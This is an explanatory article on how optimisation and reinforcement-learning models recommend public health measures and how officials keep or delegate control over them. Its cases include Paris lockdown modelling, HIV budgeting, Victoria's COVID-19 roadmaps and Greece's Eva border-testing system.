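# Human oversight of optimisation models in public health decisions

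## How an optimisation model produces a recommendation

Optimisation models in public health are computer programs that search for the policy with the best score on a stated goal. A health ministry might use one to decide when to close schools during an epidemic, which travellers to test at a border, or how to split a fixed budget between HIV treatment and prevention. The more traditional method is to draw up a few policies by hand and have epidemiologists predict the outcome of each, which leaves most possibilities unexamined. A committee can compare perhaps a dozen policies, but a government that chooses every week between lockdown and no lockdown has 2⁵² possible sequences in a year, about 4.5 quadrillion.

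Researchers disagree about how much authority the model's recommendation should have. Some think officials should treat it only as advice. Others would let it take effect automatically, within limits officials set beforehand. A third group distrusts optimised policies in general and prefers simple rules that still work when the model's predictions are wrong.

Every program of this type has three parts. An epidemic model predicts the outcome of a given policy. An objective turns that outcome into a score, such as deaths plus economic loss. An optimisation algorithm tests policies on the model to search for the one with the best score. In *EpidemiOptim*, Colas, Rouillon and colleagues (2020) built the three parts as separate software modules, so that an epidemiologist can replace the model, or an economist the objective, without changing the rest. They tested the toolbox on a year of on-off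 COVID-19 lockdowns in the Paris region.

### The epidemic model

Epidemic models come in two main kinds, compartmental and agent-based. A compartmental model divides the population into groups by state of health and uses equations to move people between them. The standard SEIR version has four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered or dead). Montes-Olivas, Kucharski and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models*, use a still simpler version without the exposed group, in which new infections arise at the rate

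β(1 − v)SI

Here S and I are the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, β is the transmission rate, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. The model represents all government policy with a single number, v, the strength of restrictions, which is 0 when there are none and rises as they tighten. With the illustrative values β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, each infectious person at first infects two others. Restrictions of strength 0.5 reduce that to one, and the outbreak stops growing.

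An agent-based model simulates individual people, each with a home, a workplace and a daily routine, and how infection spreads when they meet. It can represent an outbreak in one school, which a compartmental model cannot do because it treats everyone in a group as equally likely to catch the disease. However, an agent-based model needs far more computing and far more assumptions about how people behave. Modellers have not settled on either type. In a review of 13 studies that used reinforcement learning (a search method explained below) to choose restrictions, *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) counted six compartmental models, six agent-based models and one hybrid. The agent-based simulations ranged from 500 people to more than 10 million.

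Colas and colleagues modelled Paris, with a population of 12.3 million, using an SEIR model with extra groups for hospital patients and undetected cases. Because the exact transmission and recovery rates are unknown, the program draws new ones from a range of plausible values for each simulated epidemic.

### The search

The state is the information available when a decision is made. In the Paris case, it includes the share of people in each group, whether a lockdown is in force, and the deaths and economic losses so far. The action is the choice to make, in this case whether to lock down for the coming week. This kind of optimiser returns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy is more flexible than a calendar of lockdowns because it also covers epidemics that turn out better or worse than expected.

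Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the total future cost of each action in each state, and the first estimates are arbitrary. It takes an action in the simulated epidemic, records that week's cost and the state that follows, and corrects the estimate. In a one-step scheme of the sort that Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, describe, the correction is:

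new estimate = old estimate + α × (this week's cost + estimated cost from the next state onwards − old estimate)

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimate for "no lockdown while 1% of people are infectious" is 100. In one simulated week, the action costs 10 and leads to a state with an estimated future cost of 110. The total is 120, so with α at 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 100 to 120, which makes it 102. After enough simulated weeks (Colas and colleagues used about a million), the policy is to take the action with the lowest estimate in each state. Since the estimate includes later weeks, an action with a low cost now and very high costs next month should score badly, but the people who set up the program decide how far ahead it counts costs and how much it discounts them. The Paris case has too many possible states to list in a table, so Colas and colleagues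 used a small neural network to compute the estimates.

This trial and error has to take place in simulation. Chen and Zilka (2025) point out in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* that experimenting on a real population would be neither feasible nor ethical. An algorithm could instead be trained on records of past epidemics, but these cover only the measures that governments took, and the algorithm can make errors when it extrapolates to other measures.

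Evolutionary search starts with a set of random policies and runs each through a whole simulated epidemic, without using the week-by-week estimates. It then drops the poor performers and makes new candidates by combining and slightly altering the good ones. Colas and colleagues scored every candidate on the average of 30 simulated epidemics, because chance affects the result of any single run. Their evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks policies separately on deaths and economic loss and returns a range of trade-offs between the two.

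Both methods may be unnecessary when the epidemic model is a small set of equations. Montes-Olivas and colleagues write out the entire course of the epidemic as one large numerical problem and solve it with standard software, an approach common in engineering. They suspect that epidemiologists seldom use it because they do not know the software and expect it to need a lot of computing. One of their examples caps the strength of restrictions at 0.5 and total restriction over the epidemic at 10 units, enough for 20 units of time at maximum strength. Mathematicians had already proved that the policy with the fewest infections under these limits is a single unbroken period at maximum strength, so only the starting date has to be found.

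### The objective and its weights

The objective is the least technical part of the model, though it looks the most technical. Suppose a ministry has four candidate policies for the coming year, and its epidemic model predicts the deaths and economic loss under each. To combine these into a single score for each policy, the ministry must put a price on a death, which is the weight given to deaths in the objective.

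| Policy | Deaths | Economic loss | Total cost at €0.5 million per death | Total cost at €1 million per death | Total cost at €10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | €60 billion | €60.5 billion | €61 billion | €70 billion |
| B | 8,000 | €25 billion | €29 billion | €33 billion | €105 billion |
| C | 30,000 | €10 billion | €25 billion | €40 billion | €310 billion |
| D | 10,000 | €40 billion | €45 billion | €50 billion | €140 billion |

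Policy B dominates policy D because it has fewer deaths and a smaller economic loss. Nobody who cares only about these two costs has a reason to choose D, whatever weight they give each one. Moving between any two of A, B and C improves one cost and worsens the other. These three policies make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

The weight given to each death determines which policy on the front is cheapest, even when the epidemic model, the predictions and the search stay the same. At half a million euros per death, the cheapest policy is C, with 30,000 deaths. At one million it is B, and at ten million it is A. B and C tie at about €0.68 million (the €15 billion that B costs over C, divided by the 22,000 deaths it avoids), and A and B tie at €5 million.

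Modellers have to choose the weight themselves, because no measurement of the epidemic supplies it. Economists can estimate what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives, but whether a government should apply that figure to a pandemic, and to the old and the young alike, is a moral and political question. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a lockdown model by Khadilkar and colleagues with weights of 1.0 on lockdown days, 1.0 on infections and 2.5 on deaths. It also describes a study that ran its analysis at $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000 per year of healthy life saved. *Opportunities for improved HIV prevention and treatment through budget optimization in Eswatini* weighted new infections and deaths equally.

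The weight mattered as much in the Paris case as in the invented one. Colas and colleagues gave economic loss a weight between 0 and 1 and deaths the remainder. The policy was permanent lockdown when the weight on economic loss was below 0.2 and no lockdown when it was above 0.8. They chose not to set a value themselves, and their software displays the Pareto front and lets the user move a slider to see how the policy changes. Chen and Zilka trained one network to produce policies for different priorities and found a similar spread over a simulated 50-day outbreak. When the priority was to suppress infections, the network produced strong early measures that later eased. It produced moderate, sustained measures for a balance and none when only the economy counted. Chen and Zilka did not calibrate their economic costs against real ones, so the result shows that priorities can reverse a recommendation,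 but not at what point this would happen in a real country.

Showing officials the front, rather than choosing a weight for them, also lets them see compromises that a weighted total can miss. Suppose the example included a policy E, with 20,000 deaths and a loss of €18 billion. None of the other policies dominates E, and a cabinet might well settle on it as a compromise. Yet E never has the lowest total, because it beats B only if a death counts as less than about €0.58 million and beats C only if a death counts as more than €0.8 million. Liu and colleagues warn that studies that add lives and livelihoods into one sum can miss good compromises in this way, and that badly chosen weights make the problem worse.

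Modellers can avoid stating a weight, but they then make the judgement in another part of the model. Two of the 13 studies that Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed count only infections and give restrictions no weight. Both cap the restrictions instead, one of them at two, four or six weeks of school closure, and the choice of cap determines how much disruption is acceptable. Another of the 13 recalculates its weights automatically as hospitals fill up, using a formula that someone still had to choose. Hard limits also take extra work. Büyüktahtakın (2026) notes in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* that standard reinforcement learning has no natural way to enforce them, and Colas and colleagues had to train additional networks to predict when a policy would breach a ceiling on deaths or losses.

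### Where people can intervene

Officials can step in at five points between the first line of code and the measure that takes effect.

1. They can choose the objective, meaning the outcomes that count, their weights, and any limits on what the optimiser may propose.
2. They can choose the epidemic models, and reject one whose predictions do not fit what they know of the disease or the country.
3. They can approve or refuse each recommendation before it takes effect.
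4. They can override a recommendation and put another measure in its place, including one already in force.
5. They can withdraw the system altogether.

In decision support, the program advises and an official decides, which keeps the third point, case-by-case approval. Delegation gives up that approval and relies on the other four points, as in the system that selected arriving travellers for COVID-19 tests at the Greek border in 2020.

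The fullest record of officials working on these points comes from HIV budgeting. *How should HIV resources be allocated?* (Stuart, Grobicki and colleagues, 2018) reports that Optima HIV, a tool that combines a compartmental model with a search for the best division of a national HIV budget, had served 23 governments by 2018. Each study began with a government's request. The analysts usually took the targets from national plans in consultation with the health ministry, and district, provincial and national health departments scrutinised the model's projections. Countries judged some of the first recommendations politically or practically impossible, and the analysts could then add constraints and run the search again. This makes it hard to separate choosing the objective from refusing a recommendation, because an official who dislikes a result can have constraints added until the model produces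 an acceptable one. Doing so may be a sensible way to bring in knowledge that the model lacks, or equally a way to protect existing budgets, and the final recommendation looks the same in both cases.

### How much is in use

Governments have used this kind of budget optimisation in real decisions. Sudan and Belarus both moved their HIV spending towards the recommended division. Stuart and colleagues, several of whom developed the tool, report that most of the other governments also used the results in their planning, but they show budgets before and after the advice only for those two. *Optimizing HIV Spending Among Key Populations* draws on more recent analyses, carried out with health ministries in five Latin American and Caribbean countries between 2021 and 2025.

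Reinforcement learning has rarely been used to control epidemics outside simulations. Liu and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of its use against infectious disease. Nearly all were simulations, and the Greek border system is the only one they describe as deployed. All 13 studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review were also simulations. The learned policies generally did better than simple rules or the measures governments had actually taken, but only in simulated epidemics, typically the same ones on which the algorithms had trained. More recently, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, fitted a model to intensive-care data from England and simulated 300 days under two automatic controllers. In the simulation, both put much less strain on intensive care than the government's historical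 measures. Whether they would have done so in England depends on how well the model predicts the effect of restrictions that England never tried.

Broader reviews of artificial intelligence in public health find little use of any kind. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for tools that public health bodies in high-income countries had put into practice, and found eight reports. Three concerned chatbots, two symptom checking, two the screening of research literature, and one forecasting demand for health services. None concerned an optimiser that chooses policy. The review excluded outbreaks, to which optimisers are best suited, and its search ended in July 2025. Kim, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases*, did cover outbreaks, but included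 only 10 studies out of 600. Most were on surveillance, screening and health education, and one was on resource allocation. Even 10 may overstate actual use, since the review accepted some studies on the basis that they used official health data.

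## The view that optimisers should advise officials and never replace them

Colas and colleagues end their paper on the Paris lockdowns by saying how governments should use software like theirs. They write, "We do not think that optimization algorithms should ever replace decision-makers". They hold this view most strongly where lives are at stake, as in an epidemic. But they want officials to consult optimisers, because the programs can take a policy's long-term effects into account. They also recommend using a wide range of models and algorithms on the same problem, to reduce the harm from biases in any one of them.

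Other researchers who build such tools hold similar views. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, use a language model to propose epidemic measures, and they intend it to assist decision-makers, "not to automate them". Both papers state this position in a few sentences and do not defend it at length. A fuller argument, which draws on other supporters of the view, has six premises:

1. Epidemic measures trade some people's lives against other people's freedom and income, and someone whom the public can hold to account should make that choice. (Value)
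2. No objective can include every social, political and ethical matter that bears on the decision. (Fact)
3. Optimisers can find good policies that officials would miss, especially when the effects take months to appear. (Fact)
4. Epidemic models and optimisation algorithms bias the recommendations they produce. (Fact)
5. Using several models and algorithms on the same problem reduces the harm from these biases. (Fact)
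6. Officials who review a recommendation can supply what the objective leaves out and catch at least some of the errors. (Fact)

On this view, officials should therefore consult optimisers, preferably several, and make the decision themselves. Later sections test the claims about long-term effects, bias, diversity and review.

The word "ever" in Colas and colleagues' statement depends on the premise about accountability, because better models could weaken the factual premises. Suppose an optimiser came to make fewer mistakes than the officials who check it, so that the officials' changes usually made its policies worse. Someone who still wanted officials to decide would have to say how many additional deaths accountability is worth. Colas and colleagues do not discuss this case.

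### What an objective leaves out

Shortly before COVID-19 spread around the world, *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response* (Shearer, Moss and colleagues, 2020) proposed a computer system to help governments choose pandemic measures. The system would combine early data on the disease, simulations of possible measures and the government's existing pandemic plan, and update its advice as new data arrived. The paper's worked example is the use of antiviral drugs against pandemic influenza in Australia. If the virus causes severe illness but spreads slowly, simulations suggest that handing out the drugs liberally could avert the pandemic. If it is mild and spreads fast, the drugs mainly help the patients who take them.

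Shearer and colleagues consider this technical work easier than agreeing with officials and other affected groups on what the system should aim for and how much each kind of evidence should count. Whether people will accept a measure depends on social and political conditions, which can change during a pandemic, and the response can worsen existing inequalities. Shearer and colleagues do not expect a model's structure and parameters to capture all of this, so they want the system to present several options clearly, and not "a single optimal strategy".

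This is a good reason to expect any objective to be incomplete, but it does not show that officials fill the gaps well. A minister may know that a city's residents will not tolerate a third lockdown, but may also misjudge the public mood or care too much about the next election.

Officials also have to choose between goals even when modellers can measure each one. *Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control* (Probert, Shea and colleagues, 2016) compared seven measures for controlling a hypothetical outbreak of this contagious livestock disease among 7,837 farms in Cumbria, north-west England. It used five independently developed models, with about 100 simulations of each measure per model. The measures included culling only on infected farms, culling on all farms within 3 km of an infected one, and vaccinating cattle within 3 or 10 km. The authorities could then let the vaccinated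 cattle live or kill them.

The best measure depended on the goal. Vaccinating within 10 km and then killing the vaccinated cattle did well at ending the outbreak quickly, but in one model it was by far the most expensive measure, with a median cost of £125.5 million in compensation and vaccine, against £3.0 million for the cheapest. An exporter waiting for a trade ban to end and a farmer about to lose a healthy herd could therefore want different policies after seeing the same simulations.

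The ranking also depended on attitudes to risk. Culling only on infected farms ranked well on median cost. In four of the five models, though, it ranked poorly on the cost of the worst outbreaks, because it could not keep up once the disease was spreading fast. Probert and colleagues leave the choice of goal to policy-makers, in consultation with the people affected. They doubt that a policy-maker will ever name the exact statistic to minimise, but think modellers can find out whether the policy-maker cares more about typical outcomes or rare disasters.

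Vaccinating within 10 km and letting the cattle live, though, did well on cost, duration and number of animals culled in all five models, so people who disagreed about the goal could still have agreed on the policy. But the cost figure left out lost exports, which can make up most of the cost in a country that exports livestock. Whether vaccinated animals are killed or allowed to live affects how a country regains its official disease-free status and its foreign markets. So a measure can look best on every goal in the model and still do badly on one that the modellers left out.

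### Who answers for the decision

The accountability argument is that officials should make the decisions because they can be held to account for them, and a computer program cannot. Parliament, the courts and journalists can demand reasons from a minister who closed the schools, and voters can remove the government. An official who expects to explain a decision also has a reason to ask what a recommendation assumes before adopting it.

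Supporters of delegation can reply that a minister can answer for the choice to let an algorithm decide just as well as for any other standing rule. Defenders of the advice-only view think this makes responsibility too remote, because when a measure turns out badly, the minister can blame the algorithm and its developers can say they only followed the minister's instructions.

Recent calls for human oversight of AI in public health rest on similar concerns, although they address AI in general. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), which covers tools that gather scattered information about outbreaks and calls for human oversight before anyone uses them in real surveillance. The centre's longer report, *The Digital Health Perspectives* (July 2026), concludes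 that AI "does not displace ultimate human responsibility". Its brief on disasters, *Artificial Intelligence approaches for disaster risk management*, gives accountable decision-making as the purpose of keeping a "human-in-the-loop".

Two American physicians, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, go further in a commentary published in September 2026. They argue that public health systems cannot responsibly adopt industry-driven AI in its current state. They want stronger governance, separate validation for each population and community involvement, according to *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. They worry that AI tools learn from data that reflect poor access to care and past discrimination, and that officials and vendors play down the risks.

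These statements mostly concern chatbots, surveillance and the extraction of information from text. They show wide support for the principle of human responsibility, but people who accept that principle could still disagree about whether an official must approve every recommendation from an optimiser.

### How officials can put their values into the model

Officials who keep the final decision need a way to give the program their priorities, or most of its recommendations will be useless to them. The simplest way is to choose from a menu of policies on the Pareto front. Because a front can contain many policies, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) proposes a small portfolio. In its public health example, staff at a health organisation see three policies that affect people differently by age and education. A short menu is easier to use, but the people who design the selection method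 rule out most of the possible compromises before officials see them.

Officials can also set a hard limit on harms such as deaths or economic loss. In Colas and colleagues' program, the limit can be from 1,000 to 62,000 deaths, or from €20 billion to €160 billion in economic loss. If the program predicts that every available action will exceed the limit, it chooses the one with the smallest expected excess. An official who sets a limit of 5,000 deaths therefore has no guarantee of staying below it, and should ask for a warning when the program can no longer find a way to stay within the limit.

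Adjustable weights give finer control, but few officials think in terms of a numerical value per death. Xiong and Tambe (2025) observe in *VORTEX* that programme managers are more likely to ask for something like "increase coverage for underserved rural communities", and that finding weights to match such a request takes tedious trial and error. Several research groups have therefore tried letting staff state their goals in words, which a language model turns into an objective function.

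*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, designed for ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening. A live call from a health worker can persuade them to start again, but ARMMAN has far too few health workers to call everyone. It already uses an optimiser to choose whom to call, with the fixed goal of keeping as many women as possible listening. Behari and colleagues wanted to let staff change this goal with a typed request, for instance to give priority to older mothers.

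In their system, the language model (Google's Gemini Pro) writes several candidate objectives as code. The optimiser finds a calling policy for each, and a simulation shows how each policy distributes benefits across age, education and income groups. The language model then picks the candidate whose results best match the request and uses it as a starting point for another round.

Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests in simulations based on records of 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 is the result of calling women at random and 1 is the result of using an objective that people had written for the same request. The system averaged 0.93, and the old fixed goal averaged 0.57.

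The high average does not show how much is left to the language model. In the task that favoured older mothers, the human-written objective gave an engaged woman in the oldest group 21 times the weight of any other engaged woman. In an example that Behari and colleagues print, the language model's final version gave her only 1.2 times the weight. Both objectives favour older women, but to very different degrees.

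Ambiguous requests caused a different problem. One request concerned women who were "technically challenged", by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. The language model's final objective left out family phones and added a condition about the woman's affiliation with a charity or health centre. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to monitor which groups benefit and to correct such misreadings. Experts cannot do this by reading the objective alone because, as *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) points out, its quality depends on the policy that results from it.

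Later systems give the language model less freedom. In *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024), the user picks a social welfare function, a formula for weighing gains to one group against losses to another. A separate component then uses the formula to choose among the language model's candidate objectives.

Xiong and Tambe keep the organisation's existing objective and let the language model add a bonus for serving the people staff want to favour. After each round, the system reports the change in both. In one example, the original score fell from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of the favoured group rose from 22.0% to 27.5%.

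Xiong and Tambe present this as a way to avoid specifying weights, but their own mathematics shows that a weight remains. If λ is the weight on the original goal and 1 − λ the weight on the staff's preference, the bonus is proportional to

(1 − λ)/λ

This factor is 0.25 when λ is 0.8 and 1 when λ is 0.5, so a larger bonus means a larger weight on the preference. Staff no longer have to choose the number, because the language model sets it through the size of the bonus. They can keep control only by reviewing the trade-off after each round and deciding whether to accept it.

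### Victoria, 2020 and 2021

The Australian state of Victoria used epidemic models extensively as advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its modellers simulated policies that officials were considering and did not run an optimiser. The case can therefore show how advice works in a crisis, but not whether an automatic search would have found better policies. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes the work of a team led by the Burnet Institute, a medical research institute in Melbourne. Modellers and officials designed the scenarios together before major decisions. The government also used economic forecasts, experience from other countries and expert opinion.

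In September 2020, Melbourne was in a strict lockdown, and the government wanted to know how far cases should fall before it eased restrictions. A team from the University of Melbourne and the University of New England ran its model 1,000 times with thresholds of 25, 10 and 5 new cases a day, averaged over a fortnight, to estimate the chance of having to lock down again before Christmas. On 6 September the premier, Daniel Andrews, announced a roadmap of gradual steps with trigger points. The University of Melbourne's *'Slow and steady' exit from lockdown* says the decision was based "in part" on this model. Blakely (2020), one of the modellers, likewise calls their work an important input but not the only one in *Rating Victoria's COVID-19 Roadmap*.

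The Burnet team then examined whether the state could skip the intermediate steps and lift most restrictions at once. Abeysuriya, Delport and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Mathematical Modelling of resurgence risk*, found that if it did so on 14 September, cases rose above 100 a day within four weeks in 86% of simulations. Waiting until 28 September reduced this to 41%. Among the simulations in which cases had fallen below 10 a day by then, the figure was 17%, which supported the roadmap's use of case numbers as triggers. The government kept the restrictions in place until 28 September, then began to ease them gradually. The model did not include people's income, other illnesses or where they lived, so it could not show which communities would bear the risk.

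In a smaller decision in 2021, officials adapted the advice. After an outbreak in May led to a lockdown, they asked what could reopen after two weeks. Scott and colleagues simulated five options, from continuing the lockdown to lifting everything except the mask rule, and found that lifting more restrictions carried a higher risk of resurgence. From 11 June the government reopened schools, reopened hospitality with limits on crowding, and allowed small outdoor gatherings. This policy fell between two simulated options, one with no social gatherings and one that didn't limit them to outdoors.

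The government took a larger risk in September 2021. The more infectious Delta variant was spreading despite a lockdown, and the state planned to reopen as more people were vaccinated. The Burnet Institute (2021) fitted its model to the Delta outbreak but had to use the 2020 wave to estimate the effects of easing restrictions. The New Daily (2021) reported the result, a 63% chance that the reopening plan would lead to more patients than hospitals and intensive care could take.

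The government went ahead and tied the main steps to vaccination rates of 70% and 80%. CPSU Victoria's *Roadmap to Easing Restrictions Released*, a trade union's summary, notes that any easing also depended on hospital capacity. The Burnet Institute quotes the premier as saying that the modelling helped officials set trigger points that would leave time for further measures if hospitals came under strain. An optimiser required to keep the chance of overwhelmed hospitals below 50% would have rejected this roadmap. The government accepted the risk, presumably because it also considered the harm of a longer lockdown and expected that it could change course.

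Scott and colleagues conclude that models were most valuable when officials had to act before data were available, and that designing scenarios together made the results more relevant to policy. The authors include both the modellers and Brett Sutton, who was Victoria's chief health officer during the pandemic, so they are not neutral. Their account also cannot show what the government would have decided without the models.

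### When advice decides in practice

The main objection to the advice-only view is that advice can amount to a decision. An official with a few hours to act and only one worked-out proposal has the power to refuse it but little practical ability to do so. Refusal is also personally risky, because a minister who overrules the model and fails can't point to the experts in defence, as one who followed it could. The public would then hold an official to account for a choice that the model had effectively determined.

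There are signs of this in Victoria. The New Daily described the 2021 roadmap as "the strategy provided by the institute", although officials had helped design the scenarios. The case thresholds of 2020 also proved hard to abandon once the government had announced them. In mid-October, Blakely wrote in *So, Victoria, what do we do now?* (2020) that Melbourne could not soon reach the target for the next step, and asked how the city might open up a little anyway. Modellers had tested the thresholds as settings in a simulation, but officials could now depart from them only by openly changing a public commitment.

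The EpiWorld system raises the same concern about future tools. Memon and colleagues limit its proposals with written public health protocols, and tested it on 2,640 decisions using American COVID-19 data. About 59% of its proposals fell within the limits. Another 39% fell outside them, but the researchers considered these harmless because they only kept masks and testing in place while a wave declined. The system referred the remaining 2% for human approval. Memon and colleagues say final decisions should stay with people, yet a health department that relied on these referrals would review only about one decision in 50.

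Defenders of the advice-only view can reply that these are faults in how a government arranges its advice, and that it can correct them. Shearer and colleagues recommend agreeing on goals with officials in advance and rehearsing with the system in tabletop exercises before a pandemic. Victoria did something similar. In October 2020, with no known cases in the community, the Burnet team simulated responses to a future outbreak and found that delaying restrictions meant a longer lockdown. When 13 cases of the Alpha variant appeared the following February, the government imposed a lockdown at once, following an approach it had had months to consider.

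Defenders can add that officials should keep the power to refuse a model's recommendations even if they seldom use it, because it matters most when the model has gone badly wrong. This argument depends on whether officials would notice the failure, which is an empirical question.

The reply is most convincing for a few large decisions and much less so for ARMMAN, where nobody could seriously review every choice of which woman to call. Behari and colleagues' experts would instead watch which groups benefit and step in when the pattern looks wrong, which is supervised delegation, whatever the organisation calls it. Anyone who says that optimisers should never replace officials therefore has to specify which decisions they mean. Colas and colleagues' emphasis on life and death does not settle this, since programmes like ARMMAN's exist partly to prevent maternal deaths.

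## The view that some decisions can be handed to an algorithm within set limits

In several public health tasks, including ARMMAN's phone calls, decisions come too fast for anyone to approve each one. Supporters of delegation would let an algorithm make such decisions within limits that officials set beforehand and can change.

One reason for handing some decisions to an algorithm is that there can be too many for officials to check individually. On an average day in August and September 2020, about 41,830 households registered to enter Greece through its 40 airports, seaports and land crossings, and the government carried out about 5,400 COVID-19 tests. An official who spent two minutes checking each proposed test would have needed 180 hours to get through one day's list, which a program had to produce within minutes.

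Another reason is that a rule fixed in advance helps officials resist delay and political pressure. The harm from a restriction is immediate and visible, while the benefit comes weeks later, so officials are tempted to wait for more data. In Austin, Texas, average daily hospital admissions for COVID-19 rose from 9 on 4 July 2021 to 67 on 4 August, according to the City of Austin. At that pace they doubled about every 11 days, so a city that waited 11 days longer to act would have faced an outbreak twice the size. A published threshold lets everyone see when officials are late to act. Officials can also cite it when an industry or a foreign government asks for an exception.

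Of these reasons, volume matters for thousands of small choices, while delay and political pressure matter most for large, rare ones such as closing restaurants.

### Eva at the Greek border

Greece wanted tourists back in the summer of 2020 but could test only about one arriving household in six. New laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to obtain. The government first planned to test arrivals at random, then adopted a reinforcement learning system called Eva, which Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. The version they describe ran from 6 August until about the end of October, when Greece went back into lockdown.

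Every household had to fill in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age group and sex of the person filling it in. Eva initially treated all travellers from one country as a single type. Each week, it used LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps only the characteristics that clearly help prediction, to find groups with more infections than the rest of their country, and made each of these groups a separate type. Some regions qualified, but no age group or sex ever did, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

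Eva then estimated prevalence, the share of people infected, for each type from the past fortnight's results. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw share of positive tests was unreliable for countries with few arrivals. The program therefore pulled each type's figure towards the average for similar countries, a method called empirical Bayes:

estimated prevalence = (s × m + positive tests) / (s + all tests)

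Here m is the average prevalence for countries under the same entry rules, and s is the number of tests that average counts as. Suppose m is 0.2% and s is 300. If a country has one positive in 30 tests, the raw share is 3.3%, but the estimate is about 0.5%. If it has 100 positives in 3,000 tests, the raw share is the same, but the estimate is 3.0% because the country now has enough results of its own to outweigh the average.

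Testing only the types with the highest estimated prevalence would have caught the most infected travellers on the day. Within a few days, the program would have had no recent results for anyone else and could have missed a sudden rise in a country that had looked safe. Eva therefore gave each type a score (an "optimistic Gittins index") that rose with its estimated prevalence and with the uncertainty of that estimate. Each test went to the type with the highest score that still had untested travellers. For most of the season, about 40% of tests went to travellers who would not have been chosen on estimated prevalence alone, which made average prevalence among the people tested about 20% lower than it would otherwise have been.

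Laboratories took up to 48 hours to return results. Until new results arrived, the scores would have stayed the same, so the program would have kept picking whichever type scored highest that morning. Bastani and colleagues solved this by having the program treat each test it assigned as if the expected result had already come back. For a type with an estimated prevalence of 0.2%, the program added 0.002 of a positive result and 0.998 of a negative one. This leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it more certain, so the score falls and later tests go to other types.

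Officials set the algorithm's limits. The General Secretariat of Public Health decided how many tests each entry point could use. The national committee of experts let laboratories pool samples in groups of five but rejected larger pools and rapid tests. After meeting lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers, the designers left occupation off the form as too intrusive. Within these limits, the algorithm alone chose whom to test, except that border agents could test other travellers at their own discretion, which they did for only 0.6% of arrivals.

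### How Eva compared with other rules

Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules that allocate tests according to national statistics on cases, deaths or test positivity rates.

Greece did not try these alternatives, so the researchers estimated their results from Eva's, using inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from country A and 2,000 from country B. Eva tests 400 people from A and finds 20 infected, and tests 200 from B and finds 2. Random testing with the same 600 tests would cover 20% of the travellers from each country, whereas Eva covered 40% from A and 10% from B. Random testing should therefore find half as many infections as Eva among travellers from A (10) and twice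 as many among those from B (4), for a total of 14 compared with Eva's 22.

The method does not require a model of how the disease spreads, provided that the people tested are typical of their group and every group has some tests. Eva met these conditions unusually well because it picked travellers at random within each type and kept testing types that looked safe. The researchers still had to estimate how many people arrived, since some registered households never travelled, and they left out the observations with the most extreme weights. They estimated that random testing would have found 54.1% of the infections that Eva did, give or take 8.7 percentage points.

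The advantage shrank in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test a larger share of them. Eva then found 1.36 times as many infections as random testing. It found only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many as targeting based on national statistics, and the margins of error were wide enough that it may have had no advantage over that method. Targeting is most useful when tests are scarce and makes no difference when a country can test everyone.

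The alternatives in this comparison were also automatic rules, so the figures are good evidence that Eva was a better algorithm than the others, but they don't show how well officials would have done by choosing the countries themselves. Officials would probably have relied on published statistics, which Bastani and colleagues found to be a poor guide. They tried to predict from each country's cases, deaths and testing whether more than 0.5% of its travellers were infected. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.50 and 0.52, or 0.62 when the model could also account for differences between countries. However, the researchers treated Eva's own estimates as the true infection rates, and errors in those estimates would make any statistic look less useful than it was.

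### The decision that Greek officials kept

Greece could also "grey-list" a country, requiring travellers to bring a negative PCR test from home. Eva only recommended countries for this list. The COVID-19 taskforce discussed these recommendations, usually once a country's estimated prevalence passed 0.5%, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the decision. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer, including Spain, Belgium and Israel.

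Unlike testing at the border, grey-listing reduced the number of travellers. After a week, prevalence among travellers from a grey-listed country was 44% lower on average than it would otherwise have been, but arrivals were also 39% lower. Bastani and colleagues say that in theory they could have calculated the best cut-off for balancing infections against lost tourism. In practice they found it difficult to get decision-makers to state their preferences, and the officials "preferred to retain some flexibility" to consider other factors. Foreign relations were presumably one of these, since Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe grey-listing as diplomatically sensitive in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*.

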